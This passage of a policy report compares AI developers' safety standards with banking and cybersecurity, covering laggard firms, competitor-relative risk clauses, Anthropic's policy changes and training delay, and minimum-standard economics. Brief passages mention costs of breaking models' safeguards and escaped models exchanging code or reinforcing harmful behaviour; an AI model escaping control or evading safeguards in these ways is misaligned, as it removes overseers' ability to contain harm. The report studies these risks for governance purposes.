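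The third advantage is access. By the end of 2022 the Federal Reserve had fifteen full-time staff supervising Silicon Valley Bank, with legal powers to examine it. Outsiders who examine AI developers still depend largely on the developers' consent. More access would help, but the bank's supervisors had plenty and still acted too slowly. Bowman, the Federal Reserve's supervision chief, has concluded that more findings do not make supervision better. Delay matters even more for AI, because a developer can release several models in sixteen months, the time between the first serious liquidity finding at the bank and its collapse. An AI inspector would need deadlines for fixing the most dangerous faults, and would need to start watching a fast-growing developer before it became large.

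Banks' overlapping holdings are a better guide to AI than the way panic spreads between banks. A bank can fail because its customers leave, even if its loans are sound, and their departure can frighten other banks' customers. After an accident, an AI developer's customers may move to a competitor, which doesn't harm the competitor. Supervisors can look up which banks own the same bonds, but no comparable record shows which AI developers rely on the same training data, outside testers or safety filters. An AI regulator could ask every developer to list theirs.

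## Comparing with cybersecurity: weak defences, suppliers and shared software

Cyberattacks on companies are far more common than bank failures, so researchers can compare thousands of careful and careless firms to see which ones get hurt. Much of the harm comes from people who choose their targets, as with the misuse of AI.

### Basic protections by size of firm

DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) is an official British study of 2,112 businesses, conducted between August and December 2025. It groups them by number of employees into micro (under 10), small (10 to 49), medium (50 to 249) and large.

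| Share of businesses that | Micro | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have a formal cyber security policy | 31% | 52% | 75% | 89% |
| Trained staff in the past year | 14% | 33% | 54% | 84% |
| Review the risks from their immediate suppliers | 12% | 22% | 30% | 48% |
| Noticed a breach or attack in the past year | 42% | 46% | 65% | 69% |
| Were victims of a cyber crime in the past year | 17% | 24% | 41% | 48% |

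Two-factor login, which asks for a second proof of identity besides a password, follows the same pattern. Among micro businesses, 43% used it, compared with 79% of medium businesses and 90% of large ones. Only 24% of all British businesses had basic controls in all five areas covered by Cyber Essentials, a government-backed standard.

The bottom two rows of the table show that large firms, the best-defended group, report the most attacks. This does not fit easily with the expectation that the weakest firms suffer most. Large firms have more money to steal and more employees to trick, and they are probably better at noticing attacks.

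Most attacks cost little. The median business reported that its most disruptive breach cost £0, and the business at the 95th percentile reported £4,000. DSIT warns that a survey of this size measures rare, very expensive incidents poorly.

### The security poverty line

Some firms with weak defences could afford better ones, but others could not. A company below the "security poverty line" lacks the resources or expertise to defend itself adequately. *The Many Faces of the Security Poverty Line* (Farris, 2026) traces the term to Wendy Nather, who coined it in 2011 as an analyst at 451 Research.

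Security is harder for small firms to afford because many of the costs are fixed. Watching a network day and night takes 168 hours a week, or at least five full-time employees once holidays are included. Five people are a quarter of the staff at a company of 20, but only 0.025% at a company of 20,000. Small firms also have little influence over their suppliers. One medium-sized business told DSIT's interviewers that it had adopted a new customer database that did not support two-factor login, even though it had raised the problem with the supplier.

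Many firms near the line outsource their security. An outside provider handles it for 44% of micro businesses, 64% of small ones and 70% of medium ones, but only 42% of large ones. This is sensible for each firm, but a mistake at one provider can affect all its customers.

A fine might persuade a firm that neglects security by choice to improve, but it would leave a firm that cannot afford adequate security with even less money for it. Frontier AI developers spend so much on computing that few could plausibly claim to be too poor to test their models. The excuse is more believable from a start-up that modifies an open-weight model and sells the result.

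### Whether losses fall on the weakly defended

In raw data, firms with more security precautions often have more incidents. Gandal, Moore and colleagues found this in an official 2020–2021 survey of Israeli firms, reported in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*. One reason is that companies buy protection after an attack, and the survey did not record which came first. Another is that firms with the most to steal are more attractive targets and so have more reason to protect themselves.

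To get around this, Gandal and colleagues used an instrumental variable, which affects how many precautions a firm takes but does not otherwise affect whether it has an incident. In June 2017 the Israeli government issued detailed security guidance. Of the 993 firms in the sample that knew about it, 384 said they had implemented it fully. These firms averaged 15.8 out of 20 precautions, and 42% had dealt with an incident in the past year. The others averaged 14.7 precautions, and 49% had dealt with an incident. Dividing the seven-point difference in incidents by the 1.1 extra precautions gives a crude estimate that each precaution lowers the risk of an incident by about six percentage points.

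The full analysis also adjusts for size, industry and other features that attract attackers. It estimates that six basic precautions, such as strong passwords and up-to-date software, cut the chance of an incident from 80% to 42% for the riskiest firms, large companies that used cloud services and sold online. For large companies using cloud services, increasing the number of precautions from 13 to 18 cut the chance from 81% to 58%.

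These effects are large, but the method works only if the firms that followed the guidance were otherwise similar to those that did not. A company that works through more than 140 pages of government advice is probably careful in ways that the survey did not measure. "Incidents" also included attempts that the firm's security team had to handle, and a more watchful team would catch more of them, which would make precautions look less useful than they are.

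Insurance claims are a better measure of harm, because a firm seldom claims for an attack that did no damage. Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* compared its clients' answers to a security questionnaire with a year of American claims and warnings of possible claims, from November 2020 to November 2021. For each security measure, it divided the chance of an incident at firms without the measure by the chance at firms with it. The highest ratio, 5.58, was for tools that automatically enforce secure settings, a form of hardening. Aiming to repair serious software flaws within a week had a ratio of 2.19. Two-factor login had a ratio of 1.44 if a firm required it for all three of remote access, administrators and sensitive data, but little or no effect if the firm required it for only one of them.

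Combined with how common each control was, these figures allow a rough comparison of laggards with typical firms. Only 4% of firms lacked the hardening tools, so they are laggards in the strict sense. If the ratio reflected cause and effect, bringing them up to the usual practice would prevent about 15% of all incidents. A much larger group, 76% of firms, did not aim to repair serious flaws within a week. The ratio for this weakness is much lower, but the weakness is so common that, on the same assumption, persuading all of these firms to adopt that target would prevent about 47% of incidents.

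Neither percentage is a reliable forecast. Marsh McLennan considered each control separately, so other problems may have caused some of the incidents at the 4% without hardening tools. The repair figures are also based on a firm's target, which it may have missed.

There are clear signs that careful firms differ from others in several ways at once. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (2024), a review of 18 studies, describes research by the security firms Arete and Cyentia on victims of ransomware, which locks a company's files until it pays. Among victims with two-factor login, 69% paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. A second login step doesn't help recover locked files, so the firms that had it probably also had better backups or plans. Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports that companies that rehearsed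 their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a serious incident, even though rehearsals mainly cover what to do afterwards. Marsh McLennan suggests that planning encourages better security habits, but well-run firms may simply do more of both.

Other studies use ratings based on outside scans of a company's internet-facing systems for neglected software and similar faults. Bitsight's *Make better cybersecurity decisions with trusted data analytics* reports that Marsh McLennan compared thousands of organisations with and without incidents and found a statistically significant correlation between incidents and Bitsight's measures. Bitsight sells these ratings, so it has an interest in the result, but the review found that speed of repair was among the best predictors in several studies using different companies' data.

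The review also found that exposure usually predicts incidents better than security does. In one study of web-hosting companies, the number of addresses and domains a company managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse on its network. Adding dozens of measures of security explained only another 3%. Security can still matter, because hosting companies differ enormously in size, and one with a million websites will have more abuse than one with a thousand, even if it is more careful. A regulator trying to reduce total abuse would still want to know which large companies had more than their size could explain.

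### Why most weak defences go unpunished

People with terrible passwords lose their money less often than they would if security were only as good as its weakest point. Florêncio and Herley try to explain why in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011). In one survey they cite, 20% of people had used a pet's name or a significant date as a password, but fewer than 5% of users are estimated to have an account hijacked each year.

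Their answer is that most internet criminals attack huge numbers of strangers and need to make a profit overall. Say a criminal tries one method on many people. Person i falls for it with probability pᵢ and is then worth Gᵢ to the criminal, the whole campaign costs C, and a bank or other provider blocks the theft with probability s. The campaign is worthwhile only if

(1 − s) × Σ pᵢGᵢ > C.

A criminal's total profit from a method of attack depends on how well all the targets, taken together, resist it. This is closer to Varian's total-effort case than to his weakest-link case. A careless person can free-ride because other people's precautions make the method unprofitable and criminals abandon it.

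Florêncio and Herley give the example of a bank account containing $100, with the owner's dog's name as the password. Suppose 1% of customers choose such a password, 1% have a dog whose name a program could find online, and 1% have a username it could find. If these are independent, a criminal gets into one account per million people attacked. The method is easy to copy, and if 100 criminals use it, they all get into the same accounts and have to share the money. Each can then expect $1 per million people attacked, barely enough to cover the electricity.

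A weakness is therefore more dangerous when many people share it. If everyone is careless in a different way, no single method of attack may be worth an attacker's effort. The argument for banks holding different assets is similar, but in cybersecurity variety can protect even people who make poor choices.

Criminals would do better if they could identify profitable victims before attacking, but Herley (2016) shows in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* why this is hard. Suppose one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and a criminal needs one success in every 20 attempts to break even. The criminal then needs a visible sign that is 500 times as common among profitable victims as among everybody else. Medical tests rarely come close to that, even after decades of research on known patients.

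### When the protection of the crowd fails

The argument is explicitly limited to consumers who face strangers seeking money. It leaves out spies, attackers motivated by revenge or curiosity, and anyone set on one particular victim. Herley adds that the profit condition stops restraining attackers if the possible gain is unlimited or the attack costs nothing. Neither is ever quite true, but an attacker can get close enough to either that the protection becomes very weak.

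A very valuable target justifies individual attention. Suppose it costs $5,000 to study and attack one company, and one attempt in 20 succeeds. To profit, the attacker needs more than $100,000 from each success. Few small businesses are worth that much, but a large company that might pay a ransom of several million dollars is worth far more, and its value is usually easy to see. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, an earlier paper from Microsoft, points out that an attacker who studies each target needs value to be both visible and concentrated in a few victims.

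Cheaper attacks have the opposite effect and make ordinary firms worth attacking. If AI cut the cost of each attempt from $5,000 to $50, the attacker would need only $1,000 from each success. Information about a flaw can also become easier to get. Ransbotham and Mitra studied attacks on 960 clients of security companies in 2006 and 2007. When somebody published a software flaw without first reporting it privately, attacks spread about 12 days sooner and the risk of a first attack on a given firm rose by about half. The total number of attacks fell slightly, perhaps because security companies responded faster. But they thought attackers might have turned to firms without such protection, which would include many of those below Nather's poverty line.

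The evidence from 2026 on whether AI has made attacks cheaper is mixed. Epoch AI found that an open-weight model could turn Firefox repairs into working attacks for about $1,000 each, which suggests that some skilled work is now cheap. But the automated attacks that Unit 42 traced to one hacker's AI agent all failed. DSIT's interviewees believed that phishing, in which fake messages trick people into giving access, had become easier for criminals. Yet the share of businesses noticing any breach or attack stayed at 43%, and the share reporting ransomware fell from 3% to 1%. DSIT finished its interviews in December 2025, so these figures don't reflect the more capable models released since.

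Cheaper break-ins may also help criminals less than they appear to, because criminals still have to get the money out. Herley notes that banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves need "money mules" to pass on the money before that happens, and each mule is useful only once or twice. Using an AI model to steal passwords for a few cents would not give thieves more mules. Ransomware largely avoids this problem because the victim pays the criminal directly, so a fall in the cost of attacks would probably show up there first.

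None of this is very reassuring about the weakest AI developer. Careless internet users escape attack because there are billions of them and nobody knows which ones are worth attacking. About a dozen companies have models near the frontier, and anyone can compare their safeguards by reading a leaderboard or trying a few prompts. A person who wants help with a biological weapon also isn't looking for a profit. Florêncio and Herley's argument applies better to petty fraud with AI, where a criminal may give up if getting past a model's safeguards costs more than the fraud brings in.

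### Change Healthcare and one missing control

Change Healthcare, part of the American company UnitedHealth Group, passes bills and payments between insurers, hospitals, doctors and pharmacies. In February 2024 criminals used a stolen password to enter a remote-access system without two-factor login. Nine days later they locked the company's files with ransomware. UnitedHealth disconnected Change Healthcare's systems to contain the attack, and for weeks many pharmacies struggled to check patients' insurance and many hospitals could not get paid.

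Andrew Witty, then UnitedHealth's chief executive, told Congress that the company had paid a $22 million ransom. The attack exposed data on about 190 million people and cost UnitedHealth roughly $3 billion in 2024. In a survey by the American Hospital Association, 94% of hospitals reported financial harm and 74% reported effects on patient care.

Change Healthcare was not obviously a laggard, although the damage from one missing control seems to support the weakest-link rule. Witty said that company policy required two-factor login on systems that outsiders could reach, and that this one had been missed. UnitedHealth had bought the business in 2022 and was still updating its older technology. The company might well have answered yes to a survey asking whether it used two-factor login, which fits Marsh McLennan's finding that partial use achieves little.

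More than half of Britain's micro businesses do without two-factor login. If a criminal exploits this to get into a village accountant's files, the accountant and a few dozen clients face a month of disruption. Change Healthcare had the same weakness, but it handled about 15 billion transactions a year, and many of its customers had no quick replacement. Even a hospital with excellent security could run short of cash because of a compromised password at Change Healthcare.

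### CrowdStrike and a faulty update

A small software update, not a criminal attack, caused the outage of 19 July 2024. CrowdStrike, a well-regarded American security company, sent the update to customers' Windows computers to help its software recognise new attacks. The update made the software look for a twenty-first piece of data when only twenty were available. Because the software runs in the core of Windows, the error crashed the whole computer, and many machines crashed again whenever they restarted.

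CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then it had disabled about 8.5 million computers, according to Microsoft, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed appointments. Parametrix, a company that insures against such outages, estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion at the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft.

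The outage mostly hit firms that took security seriously enough to pay for a leading product. A business below the security poverty line, with no such software, carried on as usual. Raising every weak firm to the standard of the best would not have prevented the outage, and would have made it worse if they had all bought CrowdStrike's product. Florêncio and Herley's reason for optimism doesn't apply here either, because it depends on attackers needing to make a profit, and the outage was an accident.

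CrowdStrike did have a weak practice for testing and releasing this kind of update. It tested the update with a faulty automatic checker, then released it to everybody at once. If it had first sent the update to 1% of the affected machines and waited, it could have limited the crashes to about 85,000. The company has since begun releasing such updates in stages. The day before the crashes, a rating that averaged its performance across many practices would probably still have placed it near the top of its industry.

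### Position in the network

Change Healthcare and CrowdStrike failed for different reasons, but both did so much damage because many other organisations depended on them. Such dependence can matter far more than carelessness. For example, a careless local business might have a 10% chance each year of a serious failure that would harm only itself, while a careful supplier might have a 0.5% chance of one that would harm 10,000 customers. The expected number of organisations harmed each year would be 0.1 for the local business and 50 for the supplier, which is 500 times as many.

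Market share is an imperfect guide to which firms have this position. Fewer than 1% of Windows computers crashed in July 2024, but they included machines that controlled check-in desks and hospital records. How quickly customers can switch also matters. A supplier whose customers can move to another within an hour may do less harm when it fails than a smaller supplier that nobody can replace for a month.

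For the same reason, an AI regulator would need to look beyond a ranking of developers. A frontier AI developer may supply the model inside thousands of other companies' products, and if it updates them all on the same day, a fault in the update will reach them together. A platform that distributes open-weight models, or a company that supplies safety filters to several developers, may be in a similar position. The regulator could ask each of these suppliers who would be harmed if it failed, how long they would take to switch, and whether it tries changes on a small share of customers first. DSIT's figures suggest that the regulator cannot leave these checks to customers, since fewer than half of even large businesses review the risks from their immediate suppliers.

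## Judging whether laggards lower other developers' standards

A laggard with few customers can still do great harm if larger competitors copy it. Suppose an industry handles 100 million requests a day. A laggard with 2% of them causes 25 harms per million requests, and every other firm causes one per million. The laggard causes 50 harms a day and the other firms cause 98 in total. If a competitor with 40% of the requests lowers its protections to the laggard's level, it adds another 960 harms a day, about 19 times the laggard's own total.

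### Measuring risk against a competitor's model

Marginal risk is the difference a model makes to risk compared with some baseline, such as a world without AI or the models available in 2023. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the London nonprofit Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes companies that use a more contentious baseline, a competitor's model. If that model is just as capable and has weaker protections, such a company may decide that it can weaken its own. The brief notes that this reasoning would sound odd in aviation, where no regulator would let an airline relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

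Thirteen organisations had published a safety framework by October 2025, and at least six of the frameworks referred to this kind of comparison, some only by implication:

| Company | What its framework said in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | It might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | It could adjust its safeguards if another developer had a model with dangerous capabilities and no comparable safeguards |
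| Google DeepMind | It might relax its protection against theft if public models with weaker security were about as capable |
| Meta | A model counted as "critical" only if a catastrophe would not happen without that particular model |
| Microsoft | It considered what a model added to existing tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | It considered what a model added to public research and existing tools, such as internet search |

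OpenAI attached the most conditions. It had to confirm the facts rigorously, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer. Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk and to press the US government to regulate. Meta's wording may be the most permissive. On a literal reading, two equally dangerous models would both avoid the "critical" label, because the catastrophe could still happen if either one were absent. Williams and colleagues found it unclear, however, how Meta applies the test.

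Companies revise these documents often. The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks. The table may therefore not match every company's current wording, and Anthropic's has certainly changed.

### Anthropic's current policy

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it dropped a pledge to stop training a model that reached a particular threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that making commitments alone made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

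Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026) separates the measures Anthropic plans to take whatever others do from recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic will not promise to follow alone. The stated reason is that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic says this has not happened yet, so it changed its policy in anticipation of what a laggard might do.

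Anthropic can still use competitors' risks to justify going ahead, but it must publish how its models and protections compare with its competitors' and how the comparison affected its decision. If the argument is a major factor in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, must both approve. Otherwise the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide.

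In an appendix, Anthropic promises to delay in two cases, both involving models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that its own is safe. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong protections, it will wait until its own protections match or exceed theirs.

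Neither of these promises applies if, for example, nine competitors are about to build such a model and only eight are careful, because Anthropic is not clearly in the lead and not every competitor is careful. Anthropic has in effect written the weakest-link rule into its policy, but only for competitors near the frontier, so a careless developer two years behind would not affect the promises. Anthropic also says that it would strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix does not cover.

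Critics saw the February rewrite as a broken promise. One wrote, in a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the old policy bound the company. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi asks why any other company should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't. On that view, the damage to the industry's standards comes from a leader's example.

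### The case for lowering protections

The companies' argument is sound where the weakest-link rule holds. In the earlier example, the weakest of three capable models takes 5 hours to defeat. If the best-protected company weakened its safeguards so that they took 100 hours to defeat instead of 200, a misuser would still need only 5 hours.

The extra protection takes staff and computing power. It also blocks some legitimate users, as Hugging Face found when it investigated July's break-in. A company could spend the same money on something that does reduce risk, such as research that every developer can use.

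The argument seems strongest for protection against theft. Nobody needs to steal a model if they can download an equally capable one. According to Williams and colleagues, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to allow companies to compare their security with that of open models, but it is less clear whether the code allows the same for other protections.

Anthropic also argues more broadly that a careful developer that falls behind can no longer study the most advanced systems or influence how others build them. This argument is plausible, but a company could use it to excuse almost any decision to keep going. It is more convincing if the company can point to safety research that it could only have done at the frontier.

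### Three judgements a company must make

Before a company lowers its protections, it has to judge whether the competitor's model is dangerous, whether the competitor's protections are weaker than its own, and whether copying them would leave the total risk about the same. If a company got each judgement right 80% of the time, independently, it would get all three right only 51% of the time.

It is hard for a company to tell whether even its own models have passed a capability threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could not yet tell whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. To judge a competitor's model, a company might have to rely on published test results, which may be incomplete, exaggerated or based on different tests from its own.

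A competitor's safeguards can be hard to judge, because the competitor may keep some of them secret and others may not be visible in the model's behaviour. A company under commercial pressure also has a motive to think poorly of its competitors' safeguards. Judging them has become easier since the GovAI brief appeared, because FAR.AI and others now attack different developers' models in the same way.

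Those tests also show a weakness in OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer. FAR.AI put the cost of breaking xAI's Grok 4.5 at $58. A company whose safeguards cost over $14,000 to break could let that cost fall to $100 and still be more protective than xAI. Only the separate condition about overall risk would prevent this.

That condition depends on the third judgement. For misuse, it depends on whether misusers would switch to the weaker model. If that model is open-weight and needs powerful computers, they may find it hard to run. Two models can also be more useful to a misuser than one if each is good at a different part of the task.

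### Why the total can rise anyway

For accidents, the third judgement will usually weigh against lowering protections. A person whose chatbot encourages them to harm themselves gains nothing from another chatbot already doing the same to its own users. The 960 extra harms in the opening example occur because the large competitor exposes a new group of people to the laggard's standard.

Loss of control is similar, since a second model as likely to escape as the first roughly doubles the chance of at least one escape. Williams and colleagues add that several escaped models might exchange code or reinforce each other's harmful behaviour, and so do more harm together than the total they would do separately.

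Small steps can also add up. Imagine that the industry's accepted level of risk is 1.00, and that in each round a company accepts 10% more than the last one did:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted risk | 1.10 | 1.21 | 1.33 | 1.46 | 1.61 |

After five rounds, the accepted risk is 61% above where it started (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61), although each company can truthfully say that it raised it by only 10%. After ten rounds, it would be 159% above.

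A fixed baseline prevents this compounding. If every company may accept 10% more risk than the original level, the fifth company is still at 1.10 times that level. Anthropic now uses something like a fixed baseline for its threshold on novel biological and chemical weapons, comparing a model's help with what the best models of 2023 could offer. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer also prevents the compounding. Under that rule, standards could fall towards the laggard's level but never below it, unless a worse laggard appeared.

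Courts may not accept the companies' reasoning either. Williams and colleagues compare the situation to that of a worker who develops cancer after working at five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause it. Each mine's owner could argue that taking precautions would have made no difference, yet some legal systems would hold all five owners liable. A developer that had recognised a danger, guarded against it and then stopped would find it especially hard to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

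### Whether standards have fallen

The clearest decline is in promises to pause. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to stop on their own if their models approached a danger threshold, and that some of them cited their competitors' behaviour. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the Institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns, but readers can check at least Anthropic's change in the company's published text.

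These are also the four highest-ranked companies in the index. The overlap is partly because a company can only weaken a promise it has made, and Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral have no published framework.

Overall grades don't suggest that the leaders are sinking to the laggards' level. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), which announced the Institute's previous edition in December 2025, described a growing divide between the top three companies and the rest. By July 2026, OpenAI had slipped from C+ to C, while Anthropic and Google DeepMind had kept their grades. xAI and DeepSeek, at the bottom, had fallen further, to F. If laggards were lowering the leaders' standards, the gap should have narrowed. Still, each grade averages 37 indicators, so it could easily hide a company's decision to drop one important promise.

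Other records are mixed. SaferAI cut its rating of Anthropic's policy from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5 in October 2024 because the new version defined thresholds and safeguards less precisely. The average company score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall comes from counting more laggards, since the 2025 edition added criteria and also added companies, among them xAI and DeepSeek. The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, noted in May 2025 that xAI had missed its own deadline for a finished safety framework, but this is not evidence about other developers.

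Standards can also fall for reasons unrelated to competitors. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, eight days before activating them. It said that so few employees could steal a model that they barely affected the risk. A tally of weakened commitments would include both this change and the loss of the pause pledge, although the stated reasons for them are unrelated.

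### Copying laggards or racing close competitors

A careful company might lower its standards because a careless competitor has made its protections pointless, or because an equally careful competitor might release first. A regulator needs to know which reason applies, since bringing the laggard up to standard would solve only the first problem.

On the evidence so far, close competitors seem to influence developers' standards more than laggards do. Anthropic, the best-rated developer, adopted a broad clause about competitors in October 2024. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025 and OpenAI followed in April, so the clauses did not begin with a laggard. Kaplan's remark was about competitors' speed, and Anthropic says that the situation it fears from weakly protected developers has not arisen. Yet the fear of a future laggard did shape Anthropic's policy,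 so laggards may have some influence before they do anything.

Better evidence would come from a company using its clause. OpenAI promised to announce any change it makes this way, and Anthropic has to publish its reasoning. If the company cites a model with weak safeguards, the laggard is at least its stated reason for the change.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows how two firms can race to release too early even if neither is a laggard. In the model, each firm can release its AI system now or test it privately and decide later. If a released system turns out to be unsafe, the firm withdraws it and pays for part of the harm. A firm that releases before its competitor keeps a larger share of the market.

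Here is a simplified version. The two firms use the same technology, which has an 80% chance of being safe, and private testing would reveal the answer for certain. A safe product is worth 100 in the later period. The firms split this equally if they release together, and 70 to 30 if one goes first. Releasing early costs a firm 5 on average, because its expected share of the damage exceeds its early profits. A firm's expected gains are:

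| | Competitor waits | Competitor releases early |
|---|---|---|
| Firm waits | 40 | 24 |
| Firm releases early | 51 | 35 |

Releasing early is worth 11 more to a firm than waiting, whatever its competitor does. Both firms therefore release early and get 35 each, though they would get 40 each if both waited. The public also bears the harm that the firms don't pay for.

Similar technology makes the race more likely. A head start helps a firm only if both products are safe, because a firm with the only safe product gets the whole market anyway. If the firms share a technology, both products are safe 80% of the time, so the extra 20 from a head start is worth 16 on average. If their technologies were independent, both products would be safe only 64% of the time, and the extra 20 would be worth 12.8. If early release cost 14 instead of 5, the firms would race with shared technology and wait with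 independent technologies.

The model can also produce the opposite problem, in which firms wait too long to release. If private testing is poor, a firm may learn more by watching its competitor's customers than by running its own tests, so it waits for the competitor to take the risk. Sometimes one or both firms hold back even though releasing would increase their combined earnings. Choi and colleagues find that as the technology becomes more likely to be unsafe, the typical outcome shifts from racing to this kind of waiting, and finally to neither firm being willing to release early even if they cooperated.

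A careless firm could therefore make others more cautious by releasing first and exposing a danger they all share. But this works only if the danger becomes apparent quickly and the release can be reversed, which rules out open-weight models. When private tests are more informative than a competitor's experience, the competitor's release makes a firm more eager to release early too. In some of these cases, both firms release early only because neither expects the other to wait.

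For this kind of race, the paper suggests making firms liable for more of the harm and reducing the advantage of going first. It also suggests that regulators may have to control releases directly where firms rush for fear of missing out. It does not suggest raising minimum standards, because both firms in the model are equally careful.

### Anthropic's training delay

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute observed that AI companies' calls for a slowdown all depended on others stopping at the same time, and that no company would commit to going first. Four months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic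 wanted to better protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to safety-related projects, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. It will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making later models more capable.

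Anthropic's six-week wait is good evidence against the strongest version of the worry, that no developer will hold back while a less careful one carries on. Laggards had not improved in the meantime, and no agreement required competitors to wait too. Amodei called six weeks very substantial given that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led its nearest competitor by three months, six weeks would use up almost half of that lead. By his account, American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, and six weeks would use up a quarter of a six-month lead or an eighth of a twelve-month one. Waiting mostly gives up ground to close competitors, which again suggests that they exert more of the pressure.

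It is hard to verify how much Anthropic gave up by pausing. A reader commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company might be between training runs and busy with later stages of training. The announcement also came less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut, when a reputation for caution could be valuable. In September, when Amodei first called for a slowdown, Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race. A company that is ahead risks less by waiting, and Anthropic promises in its own policy to be more cautious when it has a clear lead.

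In the longer term, Amodei proposes that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he calls this the key step for checking whether companies keep promises to slow down. Such evaluators could compare Anthropic's earlier training schedule with what it did between November and January, and find out whether its competitors used those six weeks to improve their own protections or to catch up.

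## Raising the floor by law and inspection

Anthropic chose to delay its training run, and outside evaluators can work inside a company only with its permission. A laggard is unlikely to volunteer for either step. A government can compel it to improve, but must first decide what minimum to set, which firms to cover, which of them to inspect, and what to do with a firm that falls short.

### Setting the minimum

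The economist Hayne Leland gave the classic argument for a legal minimum in *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979). If buyers can't tell good sellers from bad ones, they will pay only for average quality. The best sellers usually have the highest costs, so they leave first. The average then falls, and the next best leave too.

Suppose three firms have safety scores of 2, 6 and 9. Each can serve one customer, which costs the first firm $15, the second $45 and the third $70. Customers would pay $10 per point of safety, but they know only the average score of the firms that are open. With all three open, the average is 5.7 and customers offer $57, so the firm scoring 9 closes. The average drops to 4, customers offer $40, and the firm scoring 6 closes. That leaves the firm scoring 2, which provides a service worth $20 at a cost of $15, for a total gain of $5.

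If the law bans scores below 6, the two better firms can stay open. Their services are worth $150 and cost $115, for a gain of $35. If the law instead bans scores below 7, only the firm at 9 can operate, and the gain falls to $20.

Leland concluded that a minimum quality standard is most likely to help when buyers care a lot about quality, when a higher price would deter few of them, when quality is cheap to provide, and when low quality is worth little to them. Leland also warned that a profession that sets its own standard will probably set it too high, because a high standard keeps out competitors.

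A minimum quality standard can help even if buyers can see quality perfectly. In *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (1991), Uri Ronnen modelled two firms that each choose a quality, pay the cost of developing it, and then compete on price. Without a standard, one firm chooses low quality because two similar products would force both firms to cut their prices. A modest minimum makes that firm raise its quality. The other firm then raises its own quality to stay ahead, but by less, so the gap narrows. Buyers get better products at lower prices relative to quality. If the minimum is so high that the low-quality firm closes, the survivor has a monopoly and the benefit disappears.

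AI developers probably would not respond this way. The better firm in Ronnen's model improves because buyers pay for quality, but few people choose a chatbot for how well it resists requests about nerve agents. Ronnen's result also depends on how firms compete. Tommaso Valletti showed in 2000 that a mild minimum quality standard reduces total welfare if firms choose how much to produce rather than what to charge. AI developers book computing capacity well in advance, so Valletti's model may fit them better.

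The better case for a minimum safety standard for AI is that much of the harm falls on people who are not customers. Even a fully informed buyer has little reason to pay to protect them. A law could therefore be worthwhile even if it made every AI product slightly more expensive and drove one or two firms out of business.

Whether forcing a laggard firm to close improves safety depends on where its customers go. Hotz and Xiao (2011) studied American rules on staffing and training at childcare centres. Stricter rules improved quality, mainly in richer areas, but reduced the number of centres, mainly in poorer ones. Some parents whose licensed centre closes may turn to a neighbour whom nobody inspects.

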